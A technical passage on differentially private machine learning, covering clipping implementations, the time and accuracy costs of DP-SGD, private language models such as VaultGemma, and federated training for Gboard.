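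Mixed ghost clipping suits ResNet-50 well. With the model's layer sizes, Bu and colleagues' rule needs at most about 0.6 MB per image for a layer's norms, instead of 102.4 MB for a full gradient. Processing eight images at a time would then take about 1.1 GB, and four such groups make up a batch of 32. Training may still take longer than the function's 60 seconds.

The standard ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which adjusts each image's activations by the average over the batch. One record therefore affects the gradients of all the others in the batch, so clipping each gradient does not bound that record's influence. For the privacy guarantee to hold, the developer has to use a normalisation that works on one image at a time, or freeze the averages at values from public data.

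### Choosing a method and spotting a wrong one

A good starting point is to process one example at a time, with plain SGD if Adam's running averages take too much memory. If this fits in memory, the implementation is already correct, and a more complicated one would only improve speed. Mixed ghost clipping suits hardware that benefits from parallel work, with groups as large as the memory for activations allows. Randomized clipping is worth the special privacy accounting it requires only when texts are thousands of tokens long and the layers are wide.

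If processing one example at a time does not fit in memory, the remedy depends on which term is too large. When the accumulator and the optimiser take up most of the memory, the options are to train adapters or compress the gradients. When the activations do, the options are to train only the last layer or, if the task is easy enough, to use a zeroth-order method. If even training the last layer needs too much memory, the training should run on another machine.

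Clipping the average gradient of a batch takes no extra memory, but with the same noise it protects each record far less than per-example clipping does. The most tempting mistake is to claim the same protection for both. *DataGuard* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference. A clipped batch gradient can lie anywhere within distance $C$ of zero, so changing one record may move it by as much as $2C$. With per-example clipping, one record moves the average by at most $C/B$, where $B$ is the batch size. Someone who clips the average to $C$ but adds the noise of DP-SGD therefore adds $2B$ times too little. For a batch of 64, a noise multiplier reported as 1 is really 1/128. Clipping a whole batch is legitimate when the claim matches the protection it gives. For example, in federated learning, where devices train locally and send only their updates, it can hide whether a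 particular device took part, provided the noise is scaled to $2C$.

An outsider can often detect this mistake from a program's speed and memory use. For a network with several layers, correct clipping requires a second backward pass, stored gradients of some kind, or slowly processing one example at a time. If a program is supposed to provide per-example privacy but is as fast as ordinary training and uses no more memory, it probably clips the batch. Storing gradients, accumulating them one by one, and fast, ghost and mixed clipping all compute the same sum, so a clear difference in accuracy between them at the same settings also points to a bug.

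A developer can test the code by turning off the noise, computing the gradient of each of a handful of examples separately and comparing its norm with the one the software computes. The two should agree up to rounding, and they will differ if the code omits a term for a shared matrix or for several tokens. Randomized clipping will not pass this test, because its norms are estimates. The developer can then add one example with a very large error to a batch and measure how far the sum of clipped gradients moves, before any division by the batch size. If it moves by more than $C$, the code does not provide the guarantee that the accountant computes.

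## What private training costs in time and accuracy

Private training takes longer than ordinary training. Each step is slower because the software has to measure and clip every example's gradient, though better implementations have removed most of this slowdown. The trainer also needs larger batches or more steps to average out the noise. When limited memory keeps the batch small, the model loses accuracy.

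### How much slower each step is

*Enabling Fast Differentially Private SGD via Just-in-Time Compilation and Vectorization* (Subramani, Vadivelu and Kamath, 2020) quotes one team whose private training ran 10 to 100 times slower than ordinary training, and another whose training time rose from 12 minutes to 14 hours, a factor of 70. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Bao and Bindschaedler, 2025) still puts the slowdown at 10 to 30 times per epoch (one pass through the training data), but it gives no model or hardware for that range and cites earlier work for it, including the 2020 paper.

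Subramani and colleagues found that most of the delay in private training came from the software. They trained six small models with a batch size of 128. For an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, an epoch took 3.6 seconds without privacy and 407 seconds with the best existing private library. JAX, a Google library that compiles the training step for the processor at hand, cut this to 8.2 seconds. For a simple fully connected network, private training took 0.21 seconds and ordinary training took 0.20. A small image network was still much slower with privacy, taking 7.3 seconds compared with 1.7 without.

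*Toward Training at ImageNet Scale with Differential Privacy* (2022) estimates that private training takes at least about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, because clipping requires one forward and two backward passes instead of one of each. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023) gives the same figure for JAX. That ratio assumes all passes take the same time, but a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass, which makes the ratio 5/3, or about 1.7. Neither figure is a true minimum, because software that computes the per-example gradients in parallel needs only one backward pass, though it uses more memory.

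Two more recent studies compared current libraries on known hardware. Rodriguez Beltran, Tobaben and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Implementation of Differentially Private Deep Learning*, fine-tuned image models on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor. McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *JAX-Privacy*, trained models of about 1, 10 and 100 million parameters on an RTX 3060, a consumer graphics card, and recorded the highest speed across the batch sizes that fitted in memory.

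| Source and processor | Software | Models | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subramani and colleagues, graphics processor | best earlier private library | six small networks | 4 to 113 times |
| same | JAX or a rebuilt TensorFlow Privacy | same | 1.05 to 4.3 times |
| Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues, A100 with 40 GB | Opacus | vision transformers, 6 to 631 million parameters | 2.6 to 3.2 times |
| same | Opacus | ResNets, from 24 million parameters | 4 to 8 times |
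| McKenna and colleagues, RTX 3060 with 12 GB | Opacus | convolutional image networks | 5.6 to 10.5 times |
| same | JAX-Privacy | convolutional image networks | 2.0 to 2.4 times |
| same | JAX-Privacy | transformers | 1.3 to 1.6 times |
| same | JAX-Privacy | state-space models, which read sequences | 1.0 to 1.2 times |

Private training no longer slows most models by a factor of ten or more, though it still can with Opacus and a convolutional network. The choice of library can affect speed more than privacy does. For the smallest transformer, private training in JAX processed 1,826 examples a second, while ordinary training in PyTorch, the framework that Opacus extends, processed 1,683.

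Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues also timed the parts of a training step. With Opacus, the backward pass rose from 164 to 681 milliseconds, which accounted for most of the increase in the whole step from 283 to 909 milliseconds. Clipping and adding up the gradients took 27 milliseconds. Ghost clipping roughly halved the slowdown from privacy and raised the largest batch that fitted in memory from 35 images to 257, close to the 268 of ordinary training. Speed levelled off well before the largest batch, so filling the memory was unnecessary.

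Ghost clipping loses this advantage on long texts. For a layer with $d$ inputs and $p$ outputs and a text of $T$ tokens, Ullah and colleagues say it takes computation proportional to $T^2(p+d)$, while building the gradient takes computation proportional to $Tpd$. In a 2,048 by 2,048 layer, ghost clipping therefore takes an eighth as much computation as building the gradient at 128 tokens and four times as much at 4,096. Their randomized method takes computation proportional to $Tk(p+d)$, where $k$ is about 32, and it halved the computation for the largest layer of a billion-parameter model.

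Compilation also adds a delay, which matters most for short runs. In the *Opacus* (2021) benchmarks, the first epoch took up to 101 times as long as a later one with JAX, and up to 625 times as long with a compiled version of TensorFlow Privacy. A serverless function that starts afresh for every few steps could spend most of its time compiling. Random batch sizes add to the delay because JAX recompiles the step for each new size. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues avoided recompiling by padding every group of examples to the same size and ignoring the extra gradients.

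Many developers avoid the problem by shuffling the data into equal batches. Training is then faster and just as accurate, but developers commonly still report the $\varepsilon$ for independently sampled batches, so the stated guarantee does not hold. *Scalable DP-SGD* (2024) criticises this practice.

These measurements all come from graphics processors. Clipping should slow training less on a microcontroller, which has little parallelism to lose. In a fully connected network with $P$ parameters, an ordinary training step needs about $3P$ multiplications per example: $P$ for the forward pass, $P$ to pass the errors back and $P$ for the gradient. Computing the norm with the ghost formula takes only a few more multiplications per neuron. The chip has to keep each layer's inputs and output gradients until it has computed the full norm, but these are small compared with the parameters.

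Generating the noise can take more computation than clipping. Each step needs $P$ random numbers, whatever the batch size. If each number takes 50 operations to generate, Case A needs 5 million operations for the noise and about 19 million to process a batch of 64. With a batch of one, generating the noise would take more than 90% of the time.

Lower-precision arithmetic can also save time. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues found that a 19-bit number format sped up private training, most of all for mid-sized models, with almost no change in accuracy. However, computers can only approximate Gaussian noise, which leaves gaps in the privacy guarantee, and they warn that coarser rounding may make these gaps worse.

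### Why the batch has to be large

The noise vector in DP-SGD has $P$ coordinates, each with standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier and $C$ the clipping norm. Its squared length is $P\sigma^2C^2$ on average, so its typical length is $\sigma C\sqrt{P}$. Dividing by the batch size $B$ leaves noise of length $\sigma C\sqrt{P}/B$ in the average gradient. The average of the clipped gradients can be at most $C$ long, and only if they all have length $C$ and point the same way. The ratio of the noise to this largest possible signal is

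$$R = \frac{\sigma C\sqrt{P}/B}{C} = \frac{\sigma\sqrt{P}}{B}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$, $R$ is about 4.9 for Case A's 100,000 parameters at a batch size of 64, and 0.08 at 4,096. For the 650-parameter last layer, $R$ is 0.4 at a batch size of 64. For Case B's 25.6 million parameters, $R$ is about 158 at a batch size of 32.

$R$ is a rough guide. Real gradients partly cancel, so the true signal is shorter than $C$ and the noise is relatively larger. But the noise is spread over all $P$ directions, and only a small part of it lies along the direction that reduces the error. Consistent gradients also add up faster than independent noise over many steps. Training can therefore work when $R$ is above 1, but it needs smaller steps and more of them. This is also why Li and colleagues could fine-tune all of GPT-2's parameters about as well as a small adapter, although the full model has a much larger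 $R$.

A memory limit reduces accuracy when it forces a smaller batch size $B$. If a device can hold 64 per-example gradients and the developer trains with batches of 64, the noise is 64 times larger relative to the signal than with batches of 4,096, at the same $\sigma$. The developer can avoid this by adding up the clipped gradients of many small groups before each update. Rodriguez Beltran and colleagues used batches of about 25,000 images on processors that could hold fewer than 300 at a time. However, if the software adds the full noise to each of 64 groups, the total noise is eight times too large, because independent noise grows with the square root of the number of groups.

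Accumulation takes time proportional to the batch size. Training ResNet-50 takes roughly 12 billion multiplications per image. If the function in Case B performs 50 billion a second, a batch of 32 takes about 8 seconds and a batch of 4,096 takes about 16 minutes, which is longer than AWS lets an ordinary function run. In Case A, training only the last layer still requires a forward pass for each example. At 2 milliseconds per pass, a batch of 4,096 takes about 8 seconds, and a thousand such steps take more than two hours.

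When $\varepsilon$ is fixed, a larger batch also lowers $R$ by less than it would if $\sigma$ stayed the same. Each record is more likely to take part in a step, so the trainer needs a larger noise multiplier $\sigma$. Suppose there are 50,000 records and 1,000 steps, with $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. Then $\sigma$ has to be roughly 0.6 for a batch of 64 and 5 for a batch of 4,096. For Case A's full model, $R$ falls from about 3 to 0.4, so 64 times the computation makes the noise about seven times smaller relative to the signal.

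Beyond that point, more computation hardly helps. Consider the extreme case in which every step uses all $N$ records. Averaging $T$ noisy releases of the same quantity reduces the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, so $T$ steps reveal as much as one step with a noise multiplier of $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$. A single step at $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ needs a multiplier of about 2. The whole run therefore needs $\sigma \approx 2\sqrt{T}$, which gives

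$$R \approx \frac{2\sqrt{TP}}{N}.$$

For Case A with 1,000 steps, this is 20,000 divided by the number of records. With 50,000 records, $R$ is 0.4, the same as for batches of 4,096. With 1,000 records on a single device, it is 20, and changing the batch size cannot lower it. Training only the last layer reduces it to 1.6, and then taking 100 steps instead of 1,000 reduces it to 0.5. A device with little data therefore has to train few parameters for few steps, even if it has plenty of memory.

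### Accuracy at a given epsilon

Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced the original results of 11 techniques for private image classification, each originally presented as state of the art. Only 7 of the techniques fully kept their advantage on other datasets or models. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images.

| Method | $\varepsilon=1$ | $\varepsilon=2$ | $\varepsilon=4$ | $\varepsilon=8$ | No privacy |
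|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network from scratch, plain training | 42.5% | – | 60.2% | 66.6% | 77.6% |
| Same network, several altered copies of each image | 56.8% | 62.9% | 69.5% | 78.7% | – |
| Fixed hand-designed features, small network on top | 60.9% | 67.0% | 69.7% | 72.4% | – |
| Large public model, private fine-tuning | 97.8% | – | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.3% |

Private training from scratch on photographs greatly reduces accuracy. Using altered copies of each image, such as flipped or shifted versions, recovers some of the loss. The trainer averages the gradients of an image's copies before clipping, so each record still contributes one clipped gradient and the privacy guarantee does not change. However, every extra copy needs its own forward and backward pass. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, accuracy was about 32% with or without the extra copies.

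Hand-designed features do better when the privacy budget is small. The method in the table passes each image through fixed filters and trains a small network on the result. It was about four points ahead at $\varepsilon = 1$ and six behind at $\varepsilon = 8$. Features learned from public data give much higher accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh reported 92.7% at $\varepsilon = 2$ by privately training a linear layer on features learned from unlabelled ImageNet photographs, as listed in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey. This is the closest evidence for Case A's option of training only the last layer, though the network that produced those features is far too large for a microcontroller.

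The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training from scratch reached 96.8% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 99.2% without privacy. Fine-tuning a large public model to recognise 37 breeds of cats and dogs in the Oxford Pet dataset gave 88.2% at $\varepsilon = 8$ and 72.2% at $\varepsilon = 1$. That dataset has only a few thousand training images, so the drop fits the formula above, in which the noise ratio grows as the number of records shrinks.

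The high accuracy of fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 depends on public images that resemble the private ones, so it is weak evidence for how well fine-tuning would work on medical scans or unusual sensor data. The privacy guarantee also covers only the records used in fine-tuning, so people whose photographs or writing are in the public data get no protection. One way around this is to pretrain on images generated by random processes. Bao and Bindschaedler reproduced 72.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 1$ with that approach, which is about 16 points above the table's best result for training from scratch but 25 points below fine-tuning the public model.

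### Private language models

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* how to divide a computing budget between model size, batch size and number of steps. They trained BERT models, which learn to fill in missing words, with 4.5 to 778 million parameters. For each size, they tried no noise and 18 levels of $\sigma/B$, the noise multiplier divided by the batch size, and recorded the loss for up to 128,000 steps.

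Every run used a batch size of 1,024. To predict the loss for another batch size, the researchers calculated the ratio of noise to batch size, $\sigma/B$, needed for a given $\varepsilon$ and number of records, then looked up the measured loss at that ratio. This saved a great deal of computation, but it assumes that batch size affects the loss only through $\sigma/B$. The researchers expect this assumption to understate the benefit of large batches.

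The best private models were at least ten times smaller than the best non-private ones. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice is to train non-private models on about 20 tokens per parameter, but for private models with $\varepsilon$ between 1 and 10, the best ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. Private training therefore uses most of its computation to process more examples and reduce the noise.

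More computation stops helping at some point unless the privacy budget or the number of records also grows. With 100 million records and $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss barely improved beyond about $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Before that point, one well-chosen configuration matched the best of three ordinary baselines with a fifth of the computation. For a model with a billion parameters, McKenna and colleagues suggest $10^{23}$ operations, records from a billion people and an $\varepsilon$ of about 10.

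These results are good for small devices in one respect, because a smaller model needs fewer resources to run after training. But even the smallest model in the study has 45 times as many parameters as Case A, so the exact ratios may not apply there.

Google applied a revised version of the scaling laws to VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters that it trained privately from the start. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as the largest openly released one trained this way at the time. Training ran for 100,000 steps with an average batch of 517,989 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, and a noise multiplier of 0.614. This guarantees $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1 \times 10^{-10}$. By the formula above, $R$ is about 0.04.

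A batch this large needs gradient accumulation even in a data centre. Each of 2,048 chips processed 64 groups of four sequences before every update. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens over the whole run, or about 53,000 per parameter. The final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B, private | Gemma 3 1B, not private | GPT-2 1.5B, not private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
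| Choosing how a text continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues judge VaultGemma about as useful as non-private models from about five years earlier. It also trails Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 had a newer architecture and training recipe, so privacy does not explain the whole gap. The team found no memorised text when it prompted VaultGemma with the beginnings of about a million training samples, while every non-private Gemma model it tested had memorised some.

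The guarantee covers one sequence, not one person or document. Some documents could enter the training data up to seven times, and for seven identical sequences, the general rule for groups of records allows an $\varepsilon$ of up to 14.

### The cost of choosing the settings

All of these results depend on good values for the learning rate, batch size, clipping norm and number of steps. A search over 20 combinations takes 20 times the computation of one run. Sinha and colleagues tried seven learning rates for each configuration in their preliminary experiments. Noise also makes the results harder to compare. When Bao and Bindschaedler trained the same network with 500 random seeds at $\varepsilon = 4$, the accuracies ranged from 57.9% to 63.5%, so a two-point gain in a single run may be due to chance.

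A developer can reduce the computation by doing trial runs with small batches. Sander and colleagues, whose work Bao and Bindschaedler survey, shrink $B$ and $\sigma$ by the same factor and keep the number of steps the same. This leaves $\sigma/B$ unchanged, so the small run gives a good idea of how the large one will behave, but it does not preserve privacy. In the earlier example, scaling a batch of 4,096 down to 64 would reduce the noise multiplier from about 5 to 0.08, which gives the records almost no protection, so trial runs should use public data.

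Searching for the best model on the private records uses up privacy budget, even if the developer discards all the others. The simplest rule adds up the $\varepsilon$ of each run, so ten runs at $\varepsilon = 2$ give a total of 20. More careful accounting gives about 7.5 if each run uses full batches, as in the example above, and the total $\delta$ is $10^{-5}$.

Stopping the search at random can make the cost independent of the number of runs. Suppose that each run, including its score, satisfies $\varepsilon$-DP with $\delta = 0$. After every run the trainer stops with probability $\gamma$, and at the end releases only the best result. For a possible result $y$, let $p$ be the probability that one run produces $y$, $b$ that it produces something better and $w$ something worse. The probability of releasing $y$ is

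$$\sum_{t \ge 1} \gamma(1-\gamma)^{t-1}\big[(p+w)^t - w^t\big] = \frac{\gamma p}{\big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)b\big)\big(\gamma + (1-\gamma)(b+p)\big)}.$$

Adding or removing one record changes each of $p$, $b$ and $b + p$ by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The whole expression therefore changes by a factor of at most $e^{3\varepsilon}$, regardless of how many runs the search takes on average. DP-SGD has a positive $\delta$ and needs a more complex analysis, for which Papernot and Steinke have developed tools.

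A factor of three is still large. If it applied to DP-SGD, a total $\varepsilon$ of 8 would leave less than 2.7 for each run. In the CIFAR-10 table, the best method trained from scratch loses nine points of accuracy when $\varepsilon$ drops from 8 to 4, and 16 when it drops to 2. The least demanding approach for a small device is to choose the settings on similar public data and train once on the private records.

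Automatic clipping leaves developers with one less setting to tune, the clipping norm, because it rescales every gradient to nearly the same length. Bao and Bindschaedler found no significant difference in accuracy between automatic and ordinary clipping on two simple datasets. Developers must not tune the random seed, because the privacy guarantee depends on noise that an attacker cannot predict, and choosing the seed that gives the best model makes the noise less random.

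### Rare groups lose more

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in every class, so its average accuracy doesn't show how private training affects rare groups. Suppose 1% of the records in a speech dataset come from people with an unusual accent. A batch of 64 contains 0.64 of their recordings on average, so their average contribution to the sum of gradients is at most $0.64C$, compared with about $63C$ for the common group. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise in any one direction has a standard deviation of $C$. At a batch size of 4,096, the rare group's limit rises to about $41C$ while the noise stays the same, so the model has a much better chance of learning from that group.

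Clipping adds to the imbalance. A model usually makes larger errors on unfamiliar examples, and these tend to produce longer gradients. If a rare example has a gradient of length 10 and a common one has length 0.5, the rare example counts 20 times as much in ordinary training. After clipping to 1, it counts twice as much. Xu and colleagues' DPSGD-F, another method in Bao and Bindschaedler's survey, adjusts the clipping for each group to make the losses more equal.

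No method can remove the problem entirely, because a model that learned a pattern from one person's record would reveal that the record was there. A developer should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group that matters, using public or consented test data if possible, since publishing results on private records also uses privacy budget.

### How little noise is too little

*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) proves a lower bound on the noise multiplier for one epoch in which the trainer shuffles the records into $M$ equal batches, so each record is used in exactly one step.

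The attacker is the very powerful one that standard DP analysis assumes, and only has to determine whether one particular record was in the data. The attacker sees every noisy update and knows the batch sizes and the sum of the other records' clipped gradients in each batch. Subtracting everything known leaves $M$ measurements, which are all pure noise if the record is absent. If it is present, one of them also contains its gradient, but the attacker does not know which.

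After rescaling, pure noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a record whose gradient reaches the clipping norm shifts one measurement by $1/\sigma$. The attacker looks at the largest measurement and guesses "present" if it exceeds $1/\sigma$. When the record is present, its measurement exceeds that threshold half the time, so the attacker misses it at most half the time. When it is absent and $\sigma \le 1/\sqrt{2\ln M}$, the standard bound on the tail of a Gaussian gives

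$$\Pr[\text{false alarm}] \le M \cdot \frac{e^{-\ln M}}{\sqrt{2\ln M}\,\sqrt{2\pi}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{4\pi \ln M}}.$$

For $M = 1{,}000$, the threshold for $\sigma$ is 0.27 and the false alarm rate is at most 10.7%. An attacker who misses half the records but raises so few false alarms does much better than chance. The trainer must either use more noise or accept that this attack works. Very large datasets hardly help, because the threshold falls slowly as the dataset grows. With batches of 256, it is 0.24 for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet and 0.17 for a collection of 5.8 billion. Ertan and van Dijk prove a similar result for independently sampled batches, with a somewhat smaller advantage for the attacker.

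Noise just above the threshold does not make training private. For CIFAR-10 with batches of 128, the threshold is 0.29, and noise at that level gives an $\varepsilon$ of at least 19.5 after one epoch and 103.7 after ten. That noise also reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 80.1% to 40.4% after ten epochs. Ertan and van Dijk conclude that DP-SGD cannot combine strong worst-case privacy with high accuracy.

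The proof supports the limit on $\sigma$, but the conclusion about accuracy rests on the experiments, which are less convincing. The experiments with noise kept the learning rate and other optimiser settings chosen for training without it. With batches of 512 instead of 128, the accuracy loss after ten epochs fell from 40 points to 11, although $\sigma$ was slightly higher. This matches what the ratio $\sigma\sqrt{P}/B$ predicts, and the theorem puts no lower limit on that ratio. Bao and Bindschaedler reached 78.7% at $\varepsilon = 8$ with batches of 4,096 and a different network, which is far better on both privacy and accuracy.

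Well-designed private training already uses more noise than the theorem requires. VaultGemma's noise multiplier of 0.614 is almost three times the threshold of about 0.22 for its dataset and batch size. In Case A, with 50,000 records and batches of 64, the threshold is 0.27, while $\varepsilon = 2$ required about 0.6. The theorem mainly shows that splitting training into thousands of batches does not keep a record private when there is almost no noise.

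The result also depends on the attacker seeing every update. In federated learning, a server may see many of them. A device that trains alone and releases only the finished model reveals less, and Bao and Bindschaedler describe analyses that give tighter guarantees for this case. Some of these analyses require a smooth loss with a single, well-defined minimum. A linear last layer with a standard penalty on large weights can meet that condition, but a deep network generally does not.

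## Private training on phones and microcontrollers

Private training can run on a server, on users' devices or on both. The choice determines whom users must trust, how much work each device does and how much noise goes into the model.

### Training elsewhere and compressing the model

The lightest option for a device is to run a compressed copy of a model that someone else has trained privately on a server. The user then has to trust the trainer with the raw records.

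Compressing a trained model does not weaken its privacy guarantee if the compression uses only the finished parameters, because the guarantee covers any later use of them. For example, if a layer's largest weight is 0.5, an 8-bit version can use steps of 0.5/127, or about 0.0039, and store a weight of 0.2 as the whole number 51. Anyone who holds the published model could do the same arithmetic, or prune the model by setting its smallest weights to zero.

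Many compression tools also use data, however. To run the whole network in 8-bit arithmetic, a tool must choose a range for each layer's activations, commonly by running some examples through the model and recording the largest value. If the examples are private, one unusual record can set the range. Suppose Anna's record produces a 9.3 in some layer and no other record produces more than 6.0. The shipped file then contains a range of 9.3 if the tool used her record and 6.0 if it did not, so anyone who reads the file can tell whether her record was used, however much noise was added during the earlier training.

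The same problem arises when a developer uses private examples to decide which weights to prune, to retrain the pruned model, or to choose the most accurate of several compressed versions. Training a smaller model to imitate the private one also reuses private data if the inputs come from private records. The developer should either use public data for these steps or add noise and count them against the privacy budget.

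### Central, distributed and local noise

If the records have to stay on the devices, the usual approach is federated learning. The server sends out the model, and each device trains it on local data for a few steps. The device then subtracts the old parameters from the new ones, clips this difference to length at most $C$ and sends it back.

With central noise, the server sums these updates and adds noise to the total. The device clips its whole update once, so it needs no per-example gradients, only the memory for ordinary training plus a copy of the starting parameters. The guarantee covers everything the device contributed, which is stronger than protecting one record. But the user has to trust the server to add the noise and not to misuse the individual updates.

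Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server. In a simple version, each pair of devices agrees on a secret random number, which one device adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. The random numbers cancel in the sum, so the server learns only the total. The server still has to add the noise that differential privacy requires.

Distributed noise removes that requirement. Each device adds a small part of the noise before secure aggregation, and the parts add up to the full amount. With local noise, each device adds enough to protect its own update, so the user only has to trust the device and its software.

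A simple average shows how much local noise costs. Suppose each of $n$ users has a number $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ gives the desired privacy. One person can change the sum by at most 1 and their own number by at most 1, so the same $\sigma$ works in both places. A server that adds noise once to the sum publishes

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big(\sum_i x_i + z\Big), \qquad z \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2),$$

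which has an error of $\sigma/n$. With distributed noise, each user adds noise of variance $\sigma^2/n$. The variances add up to $\sigma^2$, so the error is the same. With local noise, each user adds noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and the error of the average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n\sigma^2}{n^2}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}.$$

The error is therefore $\sqrt n$ times larger with local noise than with central noise. At $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\sigma$ is about 2. With 10,000 users, the error is 0.0002 with central noise and 0.02 with local noise. Reaching an error of 0.0002 with local noise would take 100 million users.

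| Arrangement | Whom the user must trust | What the device does | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training elsewhere | the trainer, who holds the records | runs the model | $\sigma/n$ |
| Central noise | the server | trains, clips, sends an update | $\sigma/n$ |
| Distributed noise | the aggregation protocol and enough other devices | also adds a little noise, rounds and masks | about $\sigma/n$ |
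| Local noise | only their own device | trains, clips, adds all the noise | $\sigma/\sqrt n$ |

The gap is wider for model updates, because the noise each device adds locally must mask a difference of up to $2C$, as with batch clipping. In Case A, with 100,000 parameters and 6,500 devices, the ratio of noise to the largest possible signal in one round is about 0.1 with central noise and 16 with local noise.

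Local noise is better suited to simple questions. To answer a yes-or-no question with $\varepsilon = 1$, a device can give the true answer with probability $e/(1+e)$, or 73%, and the opposite answer otherwise. This takes one random number, which even the smallest chip can produce. With 10,000 users, the estimated share of yes answers is typically off by about one percentage point. Google used a local method to discover new words typed on Gboard, its Android keyboard. According to InfoQ (2025), Google has since moved to a system that restricts the server to predefined analyses of the data.

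Distributed noise offers little protection if secure aggregation fails, because each device adds only a small share of it. With 10,000 users, each share has a standard deviation of only $\sigma/100$. Some devices may also drop out or omit their noise. To allow for a fifth of them doing so, each device has to add 25% more variance, which makes the standard deviation of the total noise 12% larger when every device adds its share.

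Secure aggregation also works only with whole numbers, so each device has to convert its update. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe the steps in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. The phone clips the update, scales it up, applies a random rotation that spreads large values over many coordinates, and rounds each coordinate up or down at random. If each coordinate then lies between −127 and 127, the sum over 6,500 phones needs 21 bits per coordinate, so a phone would upload 6.3 MB for a model with 2.4 million parameters.

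### Gboard

Google has published more detail about private training in its Gboard keyboard than most companies have about any such system. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the keyboard's first formal privacy guarantee in production to February 2022, for a model that predicts the next word in Spanish. Xu and colleagues later trained more than twenty language models for Gboard, each with 2.4 to 6.4 million parameters.

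A phone could take part only while it was charging and connected to an unmetered network. Each round needed updates from at least 6,500 phones, and the server added noise with a multiplier of 7. After taking part, a phone had to wait two to six days before it was eligible again. Because the server could not choose phones uniformly at random, Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that correlates noise between rounds. Its privacy guarantee depends on how often one phone takes part and how close together those rounds are.

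Xu and colleagues report privacy as a single number, $\rho$, under zero-concentrated DP, a variant of DP. Smaller values mean stronger privacy, and the values for separate uses of the data add up. A simple conversion is $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho \ln(1/\delta)}$, which gives $\varepsilon = 9.9$ for $\rho = 0.89$ and $\delta = 10^{-10}$. Their tighter conversion gives 9.01. The table shows some of their next-word models.

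| Language | Estimated phones | Rounds | Waiting time | Most rounds for one phone | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.83 million | 530 | 2 days | 8 | 1.86 |
| German | 3.24 million | 930 | 2 days | 4 | 0.48 |
| US English | 13 million | 2,800 | 2 days | 7 | 1.31 |
| US English, secure aggregation | 15 million | 1,360 | 6 days | 2 | 0.25 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 16.6 million | 3,600 | 6 days | 3 | 0.45 |

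A small population makes strong privacy difficult. With 830,000 phones and 6,500 in each round, training has to reuse phones after at most about 128 rounds. Longer waits between a phone's turns and fewer rounds overall can help a great deal, as the two US English models show. In *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, Xu describes an $\varepsilon$ of 10 as reasonable and an $\varepsilon$ of 1 as strong, so most of these guarantees are closer to reasonable than to strong.

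Private training reduced model quality only slightly. The German model was 12.5% more accurate than the simpler word-count model it replaced. For US English, Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English, private models came within 0.4% of non-private neural networks in accuracy and in how often users picked a suggestion. Smart Compose, another feature, reuses the next-word models without retraining, so the same guarantee covers it.

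These results depend on having millions of phones. Xu and colleagues found that 500 phones per round with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same quality as 6,500 with a multiplier of 7. The ratio of noise to phones is the same, but only the larger round gives strong privacy. The guarantee also holds only if Google's server adds the noise as described, and it doesn't include the privacy loss from a modest amount of tuning.

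*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) named checking the server's DP guarantees as a key challenge. Google responded by moving the training off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones encrypt their training data and upload it. Only approved programs can obtain the decryption key, and they run in protected areas of server processors that the operator cannot read. Google publishes these programs in a public log, so outsiders can check how they clip and add noise.

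The older system used less than a quarter of the phones available to it when it trained a Japanese model for 38 days. In that time, 35.5 million phones met the conditions at some point (on Wi-Fi, plugged in and sufficiently charged), but only 8.5 million contributed. Of the rest, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received some but never finished it. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all.

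When the server has all the data in advance, it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. For an English model with $\rho = 0.232$ after 5,000 rounds, this cut the required noise multiplier from 9.54 to 5.16. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with $\rho = 0.215$ matched the production model ($\rho = 0.641$) on typing speed and on how often users changed words. By the simple conversion above, $\varepsilon$ fell from 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

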